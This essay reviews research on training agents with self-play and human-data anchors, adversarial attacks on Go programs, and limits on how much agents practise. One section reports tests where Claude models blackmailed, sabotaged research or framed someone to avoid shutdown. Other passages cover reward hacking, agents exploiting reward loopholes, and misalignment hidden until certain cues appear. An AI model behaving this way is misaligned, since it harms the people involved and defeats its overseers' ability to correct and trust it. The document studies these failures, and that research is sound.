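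The self-play stage covers 20 billion decisions, or about 63 years of continuous driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A person driving an hour a day would need about 1,500 years to get as much practice.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the finished policies in 10,000 new scenes, where every other road user repeated its recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. For comparison, they included SMART, a leading imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset.

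| Agent | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

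With 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. Without an anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0% did, but this is only about one crash, because the anchored agent had just 62 at-fault collisions in the whole test.

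The anchored agent also drove more slowly, taking 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 steps for self-play alone. The unanchored agent hurried because training discounts the value of reaching the goal by 1% per step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and after 64 steps 0.53. It mostly followed the route that the human driver had taken, but was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human along it. The anchor reduced this error to 5.6 metres. In the videos, the unanchored agent squeezes through narrow gaps where the anchored one waits.

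Waymo's realism score is a broader measure of human-likeness, which compares speeds, distances to other road users and positions on the road with those in the recordings. The anchor raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with the 30-minute anchor. When every car in a scene was a copy of SMART, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% for the spiced agents. A model can apparently match the statistics of human driving quite well and still be poor at avoiding collisions.

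On its own, the 30-minute version of the anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the agent trained with it did so in 96.8%. The agent learned nearly all of its skill through self-play, and the recordings influenced how it used that skill.

### How much the anchor explains

The 30-minute anchor reduced collisions, but the anchored agent left the road more often. It completed 96.8% of scenes without doing either, almost the same as the 96.7% for self-play alone. This may well be a good tradeoff, because hitting another car is usually worse than crossing the edge of the road. Much of the benefit came from slower driving, which a designer could encourage without human data, for example by discounting late arrivals less. The comparison with ordinary self-play doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if that agent also drove more slowly.

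"Thirty minutes of human data" also leaves out the roads, starting points and goals, which came from recordings of up to 50,000 scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. An agent with the same 30-minute anchor but only ten scenes to practise in had an at-fault collision rate of 14%. Road maps and endpoints are much cheaper to collect than clean recordings of how people drive, so it is fair to count them separately, but the agent needed them.

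Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. At-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% for agents with at least 30 minutes of human data, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for SMART. Recorded cars can't react, and some drive straight into the agent's path, so the researchers also ran the same scenes with simple rule-based drivers that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. With these drivers, the three-hour anchor made no real difference (the agent was at fault in 3.6% of scenes, compared with 3.8% without an anchor), but the 30-minute and 30-hour anchors still helped.

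Neither test involved a person who could respond to the agent, and the researchers leave open how well the results would apply on real roads. They also don't know how sensitive the method is to the anchor's quality, or exactly how reinforcement learning corrects the anchor's mistakes.

### Rewards and stronger anchors

Another way to get human-compatible driving is to write the conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The reward covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and also staying centred in a lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and keeping acceleration smooth. Each simulated driver had its own random weights for these terms, which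 the others couldn't see, so an agent had to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers.

The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks and scored 0.62 for realism, better than several models trained on human data. That score isn't comparable with those for spiced self-play because the tests differed. Many of the policy's skills took a very long time to appear. For example, agents reliably merged from several blocked lanes into one only after about 90 million kilometres of driving.

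Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call GIGAFLOW's reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues object that it has nine terms that somebody had to tune. Both descriptions are partly right. The reward doesn't specify how to merge or when to let someone pass, so the agents had to learn that themselves. But "stay in lane" and "stop at red" are human conventions that a designer added. Such terms can be hard to get right. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes drivers based on GIGAFLOW's ideas that exploited the reward at traffic lights and ignored stop signs. GIGAFLOW's conventions can also be adjusted after training through an input, like Maia-2's rating. Changing one number makes the same network more likely to run red lights.

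By contrast, *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much better anchor, a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor had access to the whole scene, while each self-play driver saw only its surroundings. The method rewarded actions to which the anchor gave high probability and added a KL penalty with the policy as the first argument, as in Diplomacy. Realism rose from 0.710 for self-play alone to 0.741, against 0.766 for the best imitation model tested. Almost all of the improvement came from the KL penalty. With it in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal made the driving slightly more realistic.

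The two projects got different results with small anchors. When Chang and colleagues tried an anchor more like the one in spiced self-play, realism rose only from 0.710 to 0.716, although they fitted it to far more driving. The difference could have several explanations, because spiced self-play had twenty times as many training steps and a different simulator, action space and penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that pedestrians and cyclists repeated human recordings during training in SPACeR's main experiments, so the anchor wasn't the only source of human behaviour. But when Chang and colleagues had the policy control everyone, the anchor still raised the realism of pedestrians and cyclists from 0.648 to 0.729.

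Both groups found that once the anchor was reasonably good, improving it further added little. For SPACeR, a reference model with a realism of only 0.636 produced drivers that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues also found a flaw in the score. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park while the agent drove straight on, and the agent lost marks even though its driving was legal and safe. Where sensor errors made a recorded car appear to crash, agents that also crashed scored higher.

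Spiced self-play shows that an agent can practise for far longer than any human lifetime and still fit in better with recorded human drivers. An experience cap would rule this agent out, even though it drives in a more human-like way than many agents with less practice. Like AlphaStar's KL penalty, the anchor constrains behaviour through training without limiting the amount of practice. Diplodocus still uses its anchor when choosing each move, but in spiced self-play and SPACeR the finished network drives without one. It stays close to human behaviour because it learned to do so in the situations it trained on.

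### What a model of people cannot rule out

The main objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is that an agent can stay close to an anchor while moving far from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the anchor, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. The anchor is still a good model, only 0.01 nats away from people. An agent that matches the anchor exactly, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the anchor but infinite divergence from people, because they never take that action.

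An anchor fitted to more data will usually be more accurate in familiar situations, but in new ones a careful predictor must still give some probability to a wide range of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal version of such a predictor, Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. As evidence comes in, it shifts weight to the hypotheses that predicted the evidence best.

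If nobody has ever met a purple traffic light, two hypotheses fit every recording of human driving equally well: "people drive as they always have" and "people drive as they always have until the first purple traffic light, and then do whatever earns the most reward". The recordings therefore leave the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first unchanged. If its program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) of the first's. Once a purple light appears, an agent can follow the second hypothesis indefinitely for a total divergence of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, because the anchor already gives that hypothesis some weight and each further inhuman action makes the next one more probable under the anchor.

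Theorem 1 generalises this. Suppose something happens that has never happened before. Then for any expected reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds it while keeping its total divergence from the ideal imitator below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the amount of code needed to describe the event, the reward, and one number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the recorded people behaved.

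More data doesn't help much either. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The theorem matters only if earning nearly the maximum reward is bad. The argument assumes that it often is, because a powerful agent might earn that much by taking control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction also cannot be run on a real computer, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model.

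### The silent teacher

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The anchor was also Mixtral, before any reinforcement learning. The agent's network enforced a fixed limit on its total divergence from Mixtral over an episode of 256 tokens. Cohen and colleagues trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats, and left out one 10-nat agent that hadn't learned to earn much reward.

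The agents learned to send empty replies, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty student reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Silence also leaves room for many more replies in an episode. When the agent was allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, much of that divergence came in the first few turns, as it established the silence. Staying silent then added almost no divergence, because Mixtral's predictions depend on the whole transcript, and after several empty turns it gives another a high probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewards into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it used nearly all of the limit on the same strategy but couldn't ensure that the student stayed silent.

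A limit of 10 nats lets the agent do in every episode something the anchor does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from human teachers than from the model of them. That is plausible, but web text includes broken and badly formatted transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned from them that empty turns happen. In that case the anchor matched its data, but the data was a poor record of how teachers behave, which is still a problem for a designer who relies on the anchor.

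Longer conversations did not make the agents behave more like Mixtral, even though spreading the same total allowance over more tokens lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. The agents could therefore behave unlike teachers with little divergence, even under a limit on the total over a run, which is the kind of limit the chain rule supports. When asked to compare transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral's teaching over that of the 10-nat agents in 85% of pairs and over that of the 20-nat agents in 89%.

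The experiment supports only part of the theory, and the harm was slight. The theorem relies on a behaviour being simple because it earns a lot of reward. Silence was simple and earned a lot of reward, but as Cohen and colleagues say, the reward wasn't what made it simple.

It is less clear how far the objection applies to spiced self-play. The driving anchor's predictions depend only on the present moment, so odd behaviour earlier in a drive doesn't make further odd behaviour more likely under the anchor, unless that behaviour has brought the car somewhere unfamiliar. The anchor also comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is high at every decision where the agent gives little probability to actions that are likely under the anchor. Unfamiliar situations are still a weakness, because half an hour of competent driving contains few near-crashes and the anchor's probabilities there are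 guesses. Diplodocus puts the policy first in its penalty, so it is closer to the case that the theorem covers.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor rather than the measure of distance. They show that limiting total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, would be worse because the agent would raise the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even with a perfect model of people.

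A "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It therefore never takes an action to which any of these models assigns zero probability. If one model gives a driver a 0.7 probability of braking and a 0.3 probability of steering, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator brakes with probability 0.7 and steers with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it stops and asks a person what to do.

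If the true description is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, a guarantee that an ordinary anchor can't provide. A designer can make the set as likely as desired to include the true description, but including more descriptions leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

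Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a useful scale. The exact version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend the obvious substitute, a handful of separately trained models, for uses where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method would also limit an agent whose best ideas no person would have had.

Requests for help also take time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over all time, so requests become rare but need not stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at decision t satisfies the condition and makes about 200 requests in its first 10,000 decisions. The Diplomacy tournament allowed five minutes for each turn, so an agent could often have waited for an answer. A car that makes ten decisions a second would reach 10,000 in under 17 minutes, and it would need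 something safe to do while it waited.

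## What training history changes outside the tested situations

An imitator that asks for help can stop when a situation is new to it. Most agents act without asking, and nobody will have tested them in most of the situations they meet. The best argument for looking at an agent's training history is that it helps predict what the agent will do in untested situations.

### How much a clean test record proves

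If two agents are known to have the same policy, their training history doesn't help predict what they will do, but tests cover too few inputs to show that their policies are the same. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that many different internal designs can produce the same benchmark results. Two such designs may behave quite differently on inputs that the benchmark leaves out.

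A little probability makes the role of history clearer. Suppose some agents have a hidden fault. Let h be the share of agents with a given training history that have the fault, and q the chance that a faulty agent passes every test. If sound agents always pass, the probability that an agent is faulty even though it passed is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{hq}{hq+1-h}$$

If the tests cover every input, q is 0 and the history makes no difference. If the tests can't trigger the fault, q is 1 and the answer is h, because the tester has learned nothing from the tests. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose one training method produces the fault in 1 agent in 10 and another in 1 agent in 1,000, and a faulty agent fails 1% of tests. After 300 clean tests, an agent from the first method still has about a 1 in 185 chance of being faulty, and an agent from the second about 1 in 20,000,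 although their test records are identical. Developers have rarely trained enough comparable agents to know h, so in practice a training history gives them only a rough idea of how likely the fault is.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when testing finds no failures. If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, this chance falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 3N trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in N, or about 4.7N trials if the agent fails once.

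Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. GIGAFLOW's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Establishing such a rate would take about 9 million kilometres without an incident, or 20 years of non-stop driving at 50 kilometres an hour.

The trials also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the agent. GIGAFLOW's figure came from self-play, where every other driver had the same policy, so it is weak evidence about traffic that includes people. The rule does not help against an opponent who looks for failures, because a blunder that occurs in one ordinary game in a billion can occur in every game against someone who knows how to cause it.

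### Go programs and the ring attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any person. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". It is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

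*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group, and the attacker then captures the surrounding stones, because KataGo misjudges how safe they are. The same attack works on at least five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, however, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write that a person can understand the attack, copy it and easily tell a novice how to defend against it.

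KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by training it on hand-made positions containing rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. At first this appeared to work. Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games at a single visit, and none of 400 when KataGo searched more. After some further training, however, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

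Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried a more thorough repair of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved program. They tested the final program against the last attacker, which it had not trained against, and against a new one that had never played the earlier versions.

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
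|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 81% | 512 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. Training that attacker took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

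During the nine rounds, the program soon learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against. It then lost to attacks that used a ring of a different size or one with different stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. A tester who saw only the program's results against known attackers would have declared it repaired, while someone who knew that it had trained on particular rings had a reason to try others.

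Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines them, so they trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached nearly superhuman strength but also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose a shared mistake. This is a reasonable guess by elimination, but they didn't test it by training an equally strong program without self-play.

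The repairs did make the attack harder. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat the December 2023 network by hand in March 2024, but KataGo was playing at a single visit. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the method as difficult for people to learn. Amateurs can apparently learn to avoid the mistake more easily than they learn to provoke it in a repaired program. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has since gained support for transformers, but the team's own transformer gives little reason to expect this to fix the problem.

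### Self-play drivers in Tartu

A self-play driver can get into trouble even without an opponent trying to make it fail, as the attacker does in a Go match, because other drivers don't behave as its copies did. Three researchers at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, hope to put a self-play driver on the city's streets. In work from August 2026, they trained two networks on a map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes, without any recordings of human driving. One network had the equivalent of 630 years of practice and the other, a transformer, had 57. On one set of test routes, the transformer completed 84% of the distance on average, compared with 56% for the other network. The networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that practice was useless, but it does show that years of practice alone are a poor guide to performance.

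The researchers then watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In the training simulator, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering a junction, and a car lost reward if it touched the line while it was red. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, and in about 16% of the violations the car swerved into that lane to get around it. In the other 84%, the car crossed the line before the light turned red but was still entering the junction when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator did not.

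Both kinds of violation make sense given the training reward. But the researchers believe that GIGAFLOW's lights and rewards worked in much the same way, and GIGAFLOW ran almost no red lights. A known loophole in the reward was a good reason to test for cheating at traffic lights, but it wasn't enough to predict the result.

To test whether the cars followed priority rules, the researchers set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts. In each, a car on a side road and a car on the main road would crash if neither changed speed, and a line on the side road meant that the car there had to give way. The same policy controlled both cars. They never crashed, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

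The cars had evidently found some other way to settle who went first, and it worked because both used it. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. By the rule of three, 63 encounters without a crash exclude only crash rates above about 5%, and only for encounters between copies of the same agent.

In CARLA, other programs drive the surrounding cars. The Tartu policy sometimes tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and then neither cleared the way. The researchers concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Self-play had made this likely, as it did for the Diplomacy agent DORA, whose conventions worked mainly among its own copies. As in GIGAFLOW, the training traffic included reckless drivers, but the same network drove them all, so none had learned to drive any other way.

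The training reward was a poor guide to how the cars would treat pedestrians. It did not reward them for letting people cross, yet the transformer gave way in 85% of encounters with a pedestrian already walking over a crosswalk, usually by passing behind them. It stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb, though even that may be more than a reader of the reward function would have expected.

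### Language models with similar scores and different training

Researchers can compare training histories more directly in language models, because they can start from one model and change only part of its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests were three fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in order to reach a goal or avoid being shut down.

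The team generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked far better. The team also tried examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

| Additional training | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour in the tests |
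|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on these tests, both scoring 1%, but the model trained to give advice did better on a broader automated audit that resembled neither set of examples. In general, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A tester could not have told the two models apart by their scores alone, but would have had good reason to trust the first model's score less after learning that it had practised on near-copies of the test.

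Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This is weaker evidence, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

A short description of the training data would not have been enough to predict these results. The advice examples went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it, although both versions of the data contain advice about ethical dilemmas. Predicting behaviour from a training record may therefore require reading the examples.

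The researchers also used the record to help explain the original failures. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted through software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding tools to the training prompts made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were no use for the tasks in those prompts.

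Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then on the usual examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. A tester who examined only the last stage of training would therefore miss the cause of the difference.

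Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Both groups cheated on the programming tasks, so testers who looked only at those tasks would have had trouble seeing the difference the prompts had made.

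### Centaur's memory

Unlike the Go and driving agents, which learned from their own practice, Centaur learned from records of people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out as text the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They left the original network unchanged and added new parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the existing ones.

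The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 56% for unmodified Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept an advantage when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or switched to a kind of logic problem that was not in its training.

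In simpler tests, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, according to a Science report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). They also got it to respond with superhuman reaction times, as O'Grady (2025) reported in Science. Centaur produces text, so these were presumably times it stated rather than measured delays. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, critics object that the most basic constraints on human thinking don't limit the model at all.

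Someone who knew how Centaur was made could have predicted the digit result. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to fifty people and nine language models. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled all 20 digits in the longest lists. Telling the models to act like experiment participants did not change any model's digit span. This result is due more to design than to training, because a language model can look back at every digit in its input. Centaur kept that ability when it learned to predict people's choices. But the list of experiments it trained on includes studies of memory, which could have misled a tester.

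A limit on behaviour works better here than an instruction. Wang and colleagues made models summarise what they read in at most four notes, then answer from the notes alone. One model gained 0.61 on the digit task, on a scale where 1 means that the models' scores are distributed exactly like people's. But even this limit was better at matching how much people remember than what they forget, since the models didn't always forget the same kinds of things.

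Centaur's critics also found problems in tasks much closer to its training. When Binz and colleagues measured its predictions, they showed it a person's real choices up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Centaur produces a whole session, where it has to continue from its own choices. In one task, a player chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 turns the payout rates swap, and people soon switch machines. In some sessions, Centaur chose the same machine throughout.

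A model that always predicts "same as last time" is right on most turns, because people usually stick with the machine that is paying. But when it plays by itself, it never changes machine. In this task, Centaur predicted each step better than unmodified Llama did, but when the models played by themselves, Llama came closer to the expected pattern, which was based on a standard learning model rather than human data. Namazova and colleagues did use human data in a second slot-machine task, and found that Centaur behaved differently from people. Binz and colleagues, however, had found its scores and exploration human-like in the same task.

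Some of Centaur's success may not require its training on human choices. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one task from the original study, with no extra training on it, and several matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. Centaur can still predict choices well in experiments like those it learned from, but these findings are a reason not to assume that it is human-like in other ways. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that his team planned to make the collection of experiments five times larger, which might close some of the gaps.

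### Could wider testing have caught these failures?

Someone who thinks that only behaviour counts can fairly reply that each of these failures is itself behaviour, and that researchers found each one by testing. They trained an opponent for KataGo, watched recordings of cars at traffic lights, or asked Centaur for a longer list of digits. Training records alone revealed none of the failures, and a suspicion drawn from them can be wrong, since GIGAFLOW behaved well at red lights. A digit-span test takes a few minutes, so anyone planning to use Centaur as a model of human memory could easily have run one.

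It is hard to know which tests to run. An automated search can find failures without information about the training history, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but it can take a lot of compute. The new attacker that faced the nine-round program trained for 500 GPU-days before it won more than 60% of games at 256 visits. It also had a clear target, since anyone can check who won a game of Go. In a conversation or a drive, a tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. The training history can suggest where failures are likely, such as with unfamiliar partners if the agent trained only with copies of itself.

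Wider testing also can't replace training history when the tester needs to interpret a good result. Training on cases like those in the test makes a faulty agent more likely to pass. In the formula, q rises while h may stay the same, so a clean record is weaker evidence. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason. For their own experiments, they used models whose general training had ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. They knew this from the dates in the training record and could not have learned it from test scores.

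Some failures may appear only under conditions that testers don't think to create. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for misbehaviour in language models can hide it until particular cues appear in the context, so a test without those cues would miss it. Other conditions don't exist yet, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem on new situations applies to those.

These are reasons to find out what an agent learned from, including its opponents, its rewards and any test cases it saw, but not to limit its practice to the amount a person could get. None of these researchers showed that less practice would have prevented a failure. An agent that played only a human lifetime's worth of Go against copies of itself might have the same blind spot. GIGAFLOW's drivers practised for 9,500 years and ran fewer red lights than either of the Tartu networks.

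## Limiting how much an agent may practise

A training record tells a tester what an agent learned from. An experience cap also limits how much of it there can be. To write one, somebody has to choose a unit, such as frames, games or words, set a budget $B$, and decide which sources of experience count. If an agent gets $n_i$ units from source $i$, the rule is

$$\sum_i w_i\,n_i\le B$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1 if the source counts and 0 if it doesn't. AlphaStar learned from recorded human games as well as its own, so a cap on its own games alone would have left out 971,000 replays. The budget gets most of the attention, but the weights often matter more.

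### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced the cap now known as Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. At one action every four frames, that is a little under two hours of play. People can learn these games in minutes, while some of the best algorithms of the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps. The cap was meant to encourage faster learning.

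Their own agent, SimPLe, used its play in the real game to train a simulator. It practised in the simulator, went back to the real game for more data, improved the simulator, and repeated the cycle 15 times. In total it took 15.2 million actions in the simulator, or 152 for every action in the real game. That is about 12 days of play at normal speed, and none of it counted towards the cap.

In more than half of the games, Rainbow, a leading algorithm, needed at least twice as many real actions as SimPLe to reach the same score. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, and the two approaches tied, each ahead in 13 games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) attributes SimPLe's apparent advantage to updating its network more often, rather than to the simulator. Under the same cap on real actions, SimPLe also took more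 than three weeks to train, while the retuned Rainbow took less than a day.

Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is a human tester. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues passed the human level under the cap on practice, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% for a single model that plays all 26 games. The human testers had a similar amount of time to get used to each game, so the comparison is fair at least in hours of practice.

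### A diamond in Minecraft

Entrants in the MineRL contests of 2019 to 2021 tried to develop an agent that could find a diamond in the building game Minecraft within 15 minutes. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe before digging for the diamond.

In *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) explained that famous game-playing agents had needed so much practice that few laboratories could repeat the work, and that this much real-world practice was impractical for robots and cars. They therefore limited each agent to 8 million frames of play, or about 114 hours, and to four days of training on one graphics processor (GPU). They based the computing limit on what a consumer could buy, and neither limit was based on how long people take to learn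 Minecraft.

Human recordings didn't count towards the limit. The organisers gave every team 60 million frames of them, or about 830 hours at 20 frames a second, which is seven times the agent's own allowance.

The organisers took unusual steps to stop experience or knowledge from entering by other routes. In the second round, teams submitted only their training code, and the organisers trained each agent from scratch. They planned to delete large files first, in case they contained a pretrained network. They also changed the game's textures and scrambled the codes for actions and for the items an agent carried, so teams couldn't build their own knowledge of Minecraft into their code.

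*Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 95 teams found a diamond in 2020. The winning agent averaged 72.5 points. A run that gets as far as a stone pickaxe earns 67 points, or 99 if the agent also builds a furnace, and a run that reaches every milestone earns 1,571. The top nine teams in the second round averaged 16.4 points, down from 25.8 the year before, when teams could still specify some actions by hand.

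Agents have since found diamonds with other combinations of human recordings and practice. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that did it without human recordings but had up to 100 million steps of practice, over twelve times the MineRL limit. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, later in 2025) describes an agent that was trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only in a simulator learned from those recordings. It had no practice if only frames played in the real game count, and it occasionally found a diamond.

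### A childhood's worth of words

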